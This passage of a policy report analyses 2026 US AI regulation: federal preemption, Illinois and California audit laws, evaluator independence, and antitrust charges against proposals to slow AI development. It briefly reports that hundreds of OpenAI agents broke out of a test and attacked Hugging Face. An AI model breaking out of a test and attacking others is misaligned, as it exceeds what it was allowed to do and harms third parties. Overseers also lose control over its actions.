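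Trahan's list included no AI developer. In September Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said that large developers as well as safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). His statement is some evidence that the companies accepted the main duties in principle, but not that any of them endorsed this bill. The advocacy groups on the list had mostly asked for changes that would make the bill stricter or protect more state law, which is hard to explain if they had mistaken an industry project for a safety measure.

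### Trahan's rewrite and one audit law under three versions

In November Trahan was reworking the bill to preempt only state laws less stringent than the federal one, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Section 9 would then make the federal rules a minimum for states rather than a maximum. Her version would also require more incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him.

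To compare the effect of each version, suppose a state requires every developer with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an independent auditor once a year. The auditor checks whether the company tested its models for catastrophic risks before release, as it promised in its framework.

| Version | Audit law already in force | Audit law passed later |
|---|---|---|
| June draft | Suspended for three years | Barred for the same three years |
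| FRONTIER Act, section 9(b) | Depends on the meaning of "new" | Barred indefinitely |
| Trahan's rewrite | Stands unless less stringent than the federal rule | Stands unless less stringent than the federal rule |

The June draft would almost certainly have suspended the law, because it defined development to include testing a model before release. An audit limited to how a company monitored models it had already released might have survived. Federal audits twice a year would have replaced the state's yearly audit, and they might have protected the public better for a time if the department had licensed enough auditors quickly. After three years, the federal audits would have ended and the state could have enforced its law again.

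Section 9(b) lists outside audits as a subject states may not regulate, so a state could not avoid the ban by describing a later audit law differently. A state could perhaps still refuse to buy AI systems from a developer that had not passed an audit, since the bill preserves state procurement rules. The developer that earned $600 million last year but spent only $400 million on AI would benefit most from the ban. It would be too small for the federal audit, so the bill would remove a state audit duty without replacing it.

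Under the rewrite, whether the state's law survives depends on which federal requirements it is compared with. The federal bill already requires a large developer to undergo a yearly audit of whether it follows its framework. The state's law is no less stringent, so it would stand, though it would add little. A very large developer would also face federal assessments every six months, which cover whether its safeguards are adequate as well as whether it follows its framework. The state's audit looks weaker by comparison. But if the state chose the auditor instead of letting the company choose, its law would be weaker on frequency and stricter on independence. A judge who compared whole laws might strike it down, while one who compared them provision by provision might keep the part about choosing the auditor.

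Politico's account, as Lau and colleagues give it, leaves unclear who would make this comparison. If a statute doesn't assign the decision, courts make it when a developer sues or resists enforcement, which could take years for each law. Congress could instead give the decision to an agency, as it did in the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, which covers the privacy of financial records. That act lets more protective state laws stand and leaves a federal agency to determine which ones qualify. An agency would be quicker than the courts, but companies would have a single office to lobby, and the present administration has already ordered its agencies to look for ways to override state AI laws. A simpler clause would avoid the comparison by voiding a state law only where a developer could not obey both it and the federal law. Under that clause, the state's yearly audit requirement would clearly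 stand.

The rewrite also helps test the companies' motives, because it keeps or increases the federal duties but gives up most of the preemption. A developer that supported it would show that it wants national rules for reasons beyond preempting state law. Opposition would be harder to interpret, because a company could also object to the added duties or to paying for two audits of the same thing.

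### The new Congress

The FRONTIER Act will expire if it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. According to Saxena, Obernolte hoped in September for a November hearing and thought the House might vote in December on a package combining the act with other parts of the June draft.

Democrats will then control both chambers. Lau and colleagues put their majorities after the November 2026 elections at a minimum of 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres were a major factor in their vote. Axios had predicted in June that if Democrats won the House, the party's own AI framework would probably replace Trahan's deal with Obernolte as the main bill. Her rewrite moves toward what the House Democrats' commission and the state legislators had asked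 for, and the House could pass it without Republican votes.

It could not become law that way. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans. President Trump could also veto the bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. His administration wants a light national standard to replace state AI laws, and a floor would not do that. So Obernolte's support still matters, even though his party is about to lose the House.

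In the elections, Democrats also won six more governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments, according to Lau and colleagues. Those states could pass AI laws while Congress argues over preemption. Each new law would give companies more reason to want a ceiling, and give Democrats in Congress another law from their own party to defend.

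## Who audits the AI companies and who pays the auditors

The FRONTIER Act would have private verifiers check the largest developers, but two states acted before Congress. In 2026 Illinois ordered large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, and California passed rules for auditing organisations. Both states let developers choose and pay their own auditors. Critics of Anthropic say that some likely evaluators also have personal or financial ties to the company.

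### The yearly audit in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The state Senate had passed the bill 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported it, according to an analysis of a related California bill (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813*, 2026). This was a change for OpenAI, which two years earlier had opposed SB 1047, a state bill that also required yearly audits.

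The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same thresholds as California's SB 53, so the audit duty falls only on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own safety framework and made the disclosures the law requires. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the models are safe, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

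The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer may require it to read them on the premises and restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it. The developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report within 30 days, but may first remove trade secrets and sensitive security information from the report.

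The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which the bill's sponsor filed on 11 May, lacked the rules on financial interests and fees. Other changes between that version and the final law helped the developers. The May version would have started the audits a year earlier and let state officials read the report with only the redactions that federal law required. The final law lets developers withhold trade secrets from the state as well as the public, so the officials who oversee the law may see little more of a report than the public does.

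### The liability protection that SB 813 lost

California's SB 813 began as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. Senator Jerry McNerney replaced the text in 2025 with a plan for private bodies that would certify AI models as safe. The early versions offered developers a large reward for taking part, which legislators later removed, as the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows. Suppose a certified model injures someone, who then sues the developer:

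| Version of SB 813 | Effect of the certificate or audit in court |
|---|---|
| First AI version, 2025 | The developer has a defence to liability |
| Later version, 2025 | The court presumes that the developer took reasonable care unless the evidence shows otherwise |
| January 2026 | No special effect |
| Enacted, September 2026 | The audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

It is unclear who asked for the protection. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, as the source of the bill. The Assembly committee's analysis does not attribute the protection to any company. The drafters may have included it to give companies a reason to join a voluntary scheme. Developers would have benefited, but in June 2026 Anthropic (2026) opposed such protection in federal law, proposing that compliance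 should create no "presumption against liability" under state law.

The enacted law is much weaker than the original plan. A state agency must set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", but no developer has to hire one. The July version of the bill would also have created a seven-member commission to write safety standards. TechNet, a trade group, opposed the bill because it would add to the patchwork of state rules. The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven people could have enough expertise for every industry that uses AI. The final version drops the commission and instead requires the agency to consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This gives the companies a say in who is qualified to check them, although the presence of competitors makes it harder for one company to shape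 the criteria to suit itself.

Starting in 2029, a companion law, AB 1405, will require anyone who audits a company's compliance with California's AI laws to register with the state. Auditors may not review their own work or have a relationship with the company that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. An ordinary audit fee does not count as such a relationship. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars this only during the audit.

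AB 1405 also lets licensed accountants satisfy its independence rules by following those of their own profession. In 2025 several trade groups opposed the bill, arguing that auditors should be certified professionals who answer to established standards. Accountants have such standards, but the exemption may give large accounting firms an advantage over small technical laboratories that know more about AI. If this is control of entry in Stigler's sense, it protects accountants rather than AI developers. The registry will also cost the state money, and the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the bill.

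### Evaluators who work inside the company

A yearly audit can miss a lot. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing an unreleased model, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An auditor who came once a year might have heard about the break-in months later, while an embedded evaluator, who works inside the company, would have had a better chance of noticing it at the time.

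Dario Amodei called for "permanent embedded evaluators" at frontier companies in a September essay quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic promised to admit such evaluators without waiting for a law, and that Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. Amodei added details on 30 November. According to Hot Air, a conservative site that attacked the plan, he wants evaluators to have access like that of employees and says they could come from the government or from government-licensed private organisations.

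His model is bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside the largest banks. But a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator and will pay it $1 billion over five years. If so, the arrangement is much closer to the Illinois audit than to bank supervision, because Anthropic chose its evaluator and agreed to pay it.

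An evaluator's freedom to publish matters at least as much as its access to information. In June, Anthropic proposed that outside evaluators should be able to read unredacted risk reports, use the developer's most capable models and receive reasonable answers to their questions. They would publish their own review and state any disagreement with the developer's conclusions. They would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise criticise the company freely, including over how it had treated them. Anthropic could show that it meant this by giving Accenture the same freedom and publishing that part of the contract.

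Evaluators who work inside a company with its staff every day may come to share their view of which dangers are serious, the cultural capture that Kwak described. Rotating evaluators between companies would reduce this risk, but each new evaluator would need time to learn how the company works.

### How evaluators lose their independence

The record of credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis is a warning against letting companies choose and pay their own auditors. Banks that packaged mortgages into securities chose the agency that would rate them and paid its fee. In 2011 the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress had set up, reported that 83 percent of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The commission attributed the failure partly to flawed models, the pursuit of market share and pressure from the firms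 that paid for the ratings.

Illinois forbids audit fees that depend on the result, but it does not protect an auditor from losing next year's contract over a harsh report. Suppose an auditor charges $3 million a year and expects to keep a client for five years. If the client leaves after the first report, the auditor loses $12 million in fees over the remaining four years. Few companies are large enough to need the audit, so the auditor might not find another client to make up the loss.

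The comparison with credit rating agencies has limits. A top rating let banks sell securities to investors who could not otherwise have bought them, so banks gained a great deal from a lenient agency. An Illinois audit brings developers no comparable reward. Early versions of SB 813 would have offered a more comparable one, because a certificate that defeated a $100 million lawsuit would be worth nearly that much to the developer.

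A developer can also get a mild review without pressuring anyone, by hiring the least demanding evaluator. Anthropic's proposal calls this "evaluator shopping". It is hard to detect because the stricter candidates never get the work. Illinois makes it slightly easier to detect, since outsiders will be able to compare the published reports.

Staff who move between evaluators and developers create another conflict of interest. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to soften criticism of it. Few people understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them, and many of those people work or have worked for developers. In their letter against AB 1405, the trade groups described the supply of AI auditors as "virtually non-existent".

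### The ties between Anthropic, METR and Accenture

The accusation against METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models, concerns a shared funder. The American Conservative says METR gets part of its money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the foundation, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

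The foundation disclosed the family connection in 2017, when it announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI. It said that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei, and that Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, was a technical adviser to the foundation and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. These ties are close, but whether they give Anthropic any influence over METR depends on how much of METR's budget came from the foundation, when it arrived, and whether Karnofsky had a say in it. The American Conservative gives none of these details. Its account is a good reason for METR to publish them, but it does not show that anyone influenced METR's findings.

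METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but it has accepted free use of their models. Its investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article posted by McNerney's office. Credits are a weaker inducement than cash because they can't pay salaries, but a company can limit an investigation by refusing to provide them. METR also used the credits for a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack, and that model might share the faults it was helping to examine.

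The credits do not seem to have made METR lenient. In August it reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, an unflattering finding for OpenAI. But this is little evidence of whether METR would be equally hard on Anthropic, because OpenAI is Anthropic's main rival.

If the reported price is right, Accenture's contract is worth $200 million a year, about 0.3 percent of its roughly $70 billion in annual revenue. Accenture could afford to lose it, whereas a small nonprofit might close if it lost its main client. But a damning report on Claude could hurt Accenture's own sales. In December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group to bring Anthropic's Claude models to large firms, with training for about 30,000 Accenture employees.

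That partnership might disqualify Accenture from auditing Anthropic under AB 1405, which covers business relationships as well as financial ones. Illinois forbids only a "financial interest" and does not define the term, so a court might have to decide whether a sales partnership counts.

Hot Air goes much further, claiming that all the outside auditors are independent of Anthropic in law but not in practice. Accenture fits this theory poorly, because it is a public company with thousands of other clients and did not grow out of the AI safety movement. Its conflict of interest is the ordinary one of a supplier reviewing a customer. Hot Air has a better point about expertise, which is scarce outside the developers and the small community around them. If a law requires qualified evaluators soon, some of them will probably have past ties to the companies.

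### Which remedies would help

In its June proposal, Anthropic mentions most of the usual remedies, including some that would reduce its own control. For example, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. A company that wanted a lenient evaluator would have little reason to propose this. But Anthropic presents random assignment as an option, mainly for high-stakes cases. The basic requirement is that a developer engage a qualified evaluator with no major conflicts of interest, which would still let developers choose their own evaluators.

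The best evidence for random assignment comes from pollution control. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. The auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For one group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

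The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. Rechecking is also much harder for AI. A second inspector can remeasure a chimney's emissions, but two competent evaluators may disagree about the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. Random assignment also requires several qualified evaluators without conflicts of interest. After the financial crisis, Congress considered having an independent board assign credit-rating agencies, but it left the decision to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which never adopted the idea.

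With pooled funding, developers would pay into a common fund that pays the evaluators. No single company could then punish an evaluator for a harsh report by withholding its fee. The companies could still underfund the evaluators collectively if they controlled the size of the fund, so the government would have to set their contributions. Pooling also does little to stop developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator if each still picks its own.

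Licensing lets a government exclude incompetent evaluators and remove dishonest ones. It works only as well as the licensing agency, which AI companies can lobby. Strict entry requirements could also leave the whole market to a few established evaluators, which would make it harder to assign evaluators to AI companies at random.

Cooling-off periods address the problem of staff who hope to join the companies they review. The 12-month period that California dropped would hardly have restricted an accountant, who can work almost anywhere. But a specialist in frontier models has perhaps half a dozen likely employers and might refuse to become an evaluator. Applying the ban only to the people who lead an evaluation, and only to the company they evaluated, would keep most of the benefit.

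Government testing removes the fee, and Anthropic suggests that it could eventually replace private evaluators. But officials can also leave for better-paid jobs at the companies, and governments have interests of their own. The current administration, which would run such tests today, has publicly accused Anthropic of regulatory capture and ordered it to withhold a model from foreign nationals. A company in dispute with the White House might reasonably prefer a private evaluator, and the public would have more reason to trust a government finding if an independent evaluator agreed with it.

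Illinois could fix the main weakness in its law without building a testing agency. The state could keep a list of qualified auditors and assign one to each developer for a fixed term, with the developer still paying a set fee. The developer then couldn't choose a lenient auditor or drop a strict one. The state would also need to see the whole report, as the May version of the bill would have allowed.

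## Proposals to slow AI development together and the charge of a cartel

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. Dario Amodei acknowledged in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic. He wanted the government to help AI companies slow down together. Critics called this a cartel, a group of competitors who agree to compete less so that all of them profit. A cartel can exist without regulation, but Amodei also asked for regulation, so his critics accused him of regulatory capture as well.

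### What Amodei asked for and who agreed

In the essay, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that democratic governments and the industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls. He did not ask for a halt. In a passage quoted by The American Conservative, he wrote that the most effective method was to regulate all American frontier companies, because regulation would also cover those unwilling to cooperate. He also wanted the government to issue a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for "certain kinds of safety conversations".

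Sam Altman agreed that companies needed to pace frontier AI development, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither had endorsed the whole plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and cited Meta's own decision to delay a model, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

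President Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that request new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). By October the administration was calling the exemption request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 said the companies wanted a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which would go well beyond a waiver allowing them to talk to each other.

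### The waiting period and the six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Two of the five principles it proposes for federal law concern pace. Under one, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future models. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei compared the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it is meant to keep recursive self-improvement from accelerating out of control. Under the other principle, as Common Dreams summarised it, companies would have to meet mandatory safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

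Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait, which exempts safety research. It also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that it had freed staff to fix more than 18,000 security issues (The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*). Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of at least 60 days. He may fear that a company waiting that long alone would fall behind, but Anthropic has not yet shown that it can work under the rule it recommends.

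A waiting period slows research by less than its full length, because researchers can keep using the previous model. The time lost is

delay = W × (1 − s₁ ÷ s₂)

where W is the length of the wait, s₁ the speed of research with the old model's help and s₂ the speed with the new one's. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Suppose, then, that the old model doubles the speed of research and the new one would raise it to 2.5 times. A 90-day wait costs 18 days, and Anthropic's 14-day wait costs less than three. If the new model would instead make research ten times as fast, the 90-day wait costs 72 days. The rule therefore works as a control rod should, doing little in ordinary conditions and much more when a model is a very large advance.

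People who fear the technology most find this inadequate. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, said that nothing Amodei proposed would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on superintelligent AI and a pause in advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. Common Dreams reported that Sanders compared AI development to a car speeding towards a cliff, whose driver must brake, not just slow down. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. The ban would also be hard to apply. According to WLRN, a summary of the bill defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance", and people could argue for years about whether a given model meets that definition.

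Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, made a capture argument from this side. They think nobody can reliably judge how dangerous a future model will be, so companies might carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". They worry that the rules would restrain the leading companies too little, while people who call the plan a cartel worry that it would restrain competition a great deal. If Yoon is right that the waits would slow progress only a little, a cartel built on them would not restrict much.

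### How a slowdown could work as a cartel

An ordinary cartel raises prices by producing less. AI developers compete largely by releasing better models, so the equivalent for them is an agreement to improve their models more slowly. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies, warns that a plaintiff could describe such an agreement as one to restrict output or slow innovation.

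A joint slowdown would let the companies spend less. Training frontier models is very expensive, but a company that cuts back alone risks losing its customers to a better model. If every company cuts back, none falls behind. According to The American Conservative, this explains why companies that are losing money are enthusiastic about slowing down together. Erick Erickson made a similar point in The Alpena News, writing that OpenAI was on track to lose about $14 billion in 2026. The motive is weaker for Anthropic, which by September had reported two profitable quarters in a row, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026).

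The leading company would gain most from a joint slowdown. If every company improved at half its former speed, a rival that was four months from reaching the leader's present level would need eight, and the leader could sell the best model for longer.

A private agreement to slow development would not bind outsiders, who could keep improving their models and take the members' customers. The members would therefore need a law that imposed the same limits on everyone. Erickson thinks the main target of such a law is Meta, whose open-weight models he puts about four months behind the best closed ones. He argues that this gap will close unless Washington keeps it open. The members would also need a way to catch one another cheating. The American Conservative compares Amodei's plan for outside evaluators to the published rates that 19th-century railroads wanted, which would have exposed any railroad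 that secretly undercut the others.

The argument is coherent, but the companies' conduct since September does not fit it well. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, although Hassabis had agreed with Amodei. If the companies had agreed to slow their releases, Google did not keep to the agreement.

Some critics object mainly to who would design the slowdown. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, wrote that "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" could not write the rules for such an important technology. Gomez has a commercial interest in saying so, but Cohere is also the kind of smaller competitor that a cartel would hurt. Noah also did not want AI companies to write the rules, but he called Trump a fool for saying that no rules were needed.

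Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, believes Amodei is sincere but thinks the September proposals all benefit Anthropic, which he considers the current leader, and that the company would revise them if they got in its way. He noted that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone Anthropic's public share sale, which took place in November. Karpf prefers outside enforcement and cites the argument of Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, that the agency could do much more with its existing powers.

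### What antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It does not stop a company from slowing down on its own, so Anthropic needed no permission for its 14-day wait or its six-week delay. An agreement with OpenAI and Google to do the same could violate it. Courts treat price-fixing as illegal in itself, but they judge many other agreements by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

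Antitrust law does not easily count safety as a benefit of an agreement among competitors. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), a professional society had forbidden engineers to bid against one another on price, arguing that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court ruled against the society because competitors may not defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making nearly the same argument.

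Experts disagree about whether the companies need an antitrust exemption, but they may have different kinds of cooperation in mind. Several told Reuters that existing law already allows coordination to prevent a catastrophe, and cited an earlier government statement permitting companies to share information about cyberattacks. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, also saw no need for a waiver to talk about safety. It is plausible that companies need no exemption for conversations and shared tests, but Holland & Knight found that existing statutory protections only partly cover agreements on the pace of development.

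Official guidance would help here, but the government withdrew its guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by August 2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. Felstead (2025) argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies even from clearly beneficial cooperation.

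In Buist v. Anthropic, filed in California on 18 September, four consumers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of agreeing to improve competing products more slowly. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint cites public statements and press reports but no internal documents. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that he knew the plan was legally risky, and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver as a sign of intent. But people can endorse an idea in public without committing their companies to anything, so the plaintiffs will need evidence that the companies made a commitment. Google's autumn releases do not support the claim that it agreed to slow down.

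### What the Schiff–Banks bill would permit

Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed an exemption in July, before Amodei's first essay. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would protect two kinds of cooperation from antitrust law:

| | Sharing information or help | Agreeing to delay or limit AI |
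|---|---|---|
| Permitted purpose | Dealing with a covered security risk | Reducing a covered security risk |
| Notice to the Justice Department | Not required | Required in writing beforehand |
| Express ban on price-fixing, dividing markets and boycotts | Yes | No |

The covered risks include help with weapons of mass destruction, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of human control over an AI system, and theft by a hostile state. They also include AI that improves itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of these harms. Companies could agree to delay training as well as release, so an agreement to wait 90 days before using a new model for research could qualify.

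The bill has real safeguards. A company claiming the exemption in court would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that any other purposes were an insubstantial part of the agreement. An executive's email about saving money would make that standard difficult to meet. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop an agreement reasonably likely to increase security risks overall.

But the companies would only have to notify the Justice Department, not wait for its approval, and the department would have to keep the notice secret. The bill sets no maximum length for a delay, and its express ban on dividing markets doesn't apply to agreements to delay or limit deployment. Two developers could therefore cite the danger of weapons and agree that one will stay out of cybersecurity tools and the other out of biology tools, which would also divide a market. They should lose in court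 if the commercial motive was substantial, but a customer can't sue over an undisclosed agreement. Congress could fix most of this by extending the ban to these agreements, setting a time limit and publishing the notices once the danger has passed.

An earlier version gave regulators more control. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bob Latta offered in June, required companies to notify the FTC as well. It also denied the exemption to any company that either agency found to be acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition. The July bill drops both provisions.

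The sponsors mainly present the bill as a defence against China. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, concentrates on distillation, in which a company trains a cheaper model on the outputs of someone else's. According to the summary, Anthropic caught Chinese laboratories using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for this. To stop such attacks, companies need to share information, which the first half of the exemption would cover, but they don't need to delay their own models. The summary's incomplete list of supporters includes Google and Encode but not Anthropic or OpenAI. Senators also tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026).

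### Whether the leader would gain

The effect of a waiting period on competition depends on which models it covers. Suppose the leading company finishes a model on 1 January and a rival finishes an equally good one on 1 May. If each must wait 90 days, the leader can start using its model for research on 1 April and the rival on 30 July, so the leader is still four months ahead. If the wait applies only to models better than any that already exist, the rival can start on 1 May and the lead shrinks to one month.

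The cartel argument holds for a uniform wait, which would preserve the leader's advantage, but not for a wait that only the leader has to observe. Anthropic's own 14-day rule, according to Freedom Bunker, covers models that "advance the frontier", which sounds closer to a wait for the leader alone. A law written that way would be hard to explain as the leader protecting itself. The ban that Casar and Sanders want would be even harder to explain that way, since the leaders would have to stop at the limit while everyone else caught up.

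A company could still sell its new model during either kind of wait. This makes the rule less dangerous to startups than the licence Altman proposed in 2023, which could have kept a new company's only product off the market.

The rule linking capability to safeguards is harder to judge. The leader would reach each threshold first and have to work out how to meet its requirements. Rivals could copy the leader's methods and pass more quickly if it published them, but the rule could protect its lead if it kept them secret or helped to write the threshold around them.

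### What a delay costs

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He also said that American models rarely lead Chinese ones by more than six to twelve months. Six weeks is 12 to 23 percent of a lead that size. No other company had publicly promised to match the delay, so Anthropic took a risk that a cartel member would avoid. It limited the harm to its business by continuing to sell its existing models and by doing security work it would eventually have needed to do.

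AI-related shares fell worldwide on 14 September, the first trading day after the call to slow down, according to Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). This is weak evidence against the charge of a cartel. If investors had expected a profitable cartel, its members' shares should have risen, but Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet publicly traded. A slowdown that saved them money could still hurt the companies that sell them chips and data centres.

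A delay would also harm customers, who would wait longer for better models. That could easily be worthwhile if the delay prevented a serious attack, but not if it merely let every company spend less. Outsiders might be unable to tell which was happening for months.

### A public rule, a private agreement and the White House accord

Since Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight (1961), the Supreme Court has allowed competitors to lobby together for a law, even when they hope it will hurt a rival. If Congress imposed a waiting period, companies could obey it without agreeing on anything with each other. They would need an antitrust exemption only for agreements that came before the law or went beyond it. A company that mainly wants a public rule should therefore be willing to give up the exemption, and Anthropic could answer much of Ferguson's suspicion by saying it would.

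A public rule also has the advantage that legislators debate it openly, outsiders can object, and courts can review how an agency applies it. But a law can also hold a cartel together better than any private agreement, because the state punishes members who cheat and newcomers who refuse to join. The Civil Aeronautics Board kept new long-distance airlines out for decades. In Amodei's plan, the agency's discretion to extend a wait is the power most open to similar abuse, since a well-connected company could lobby to make its rival wait longer. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, complained that Amodei, who had a great deal to say about controlling AI, said nothing about controlling the officials in charge of it.

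The American Conservative's best historical comparison is the National Recovery Administration of 1933, under which industries drafted their own codes of competition and the president gave them the force of law. The Supreme Court struck the program down in 1935. The Schiff–Banks bill resembles it more than a law on waiting periods does, because companies would decide for themselves what to restrict. The bill is looser in one respect, because those restrictions would not need the president's approval. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposed structured safety talks instead.

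The administration chose a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Because these commitments concern oversight rather than the speed of development, they raise little risk of a cartel, and Meta could join without accepting the slowdown that Zuckerberg had thought unnecessary. They also place no duty on startups that didn't sign.

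Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. A company that broke its promises would risk embarrassment and the president's displeasure. The accord therefore supports the left's complaint more than the right's, because companies can cite it to argue against binding laws. Anthropic has not used it that way. Two months after signing, Amodei cited the accord approvingly but still asked Congress for legislation.

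## The federal rules that Anthropic and OpenAI proposed

In June 2026 Anthropic published the Advanced AI Framework, an outline of the federal law it wanted. In October Politico obtained a draft bill that the company had shown to a few congressional offices. The draft would have given the government less power to stop a dangerous model than the framework had suggested, and it would have overridden parts of state laws that Anthropic had supported. Six weeks later Dario Amodei asked for much stricter rules. OpenAI also called for binding national rules in 2026, after arguing for two years that the federal government, not the states, should handle frontier models.

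### Anthropic's framework of June 2026

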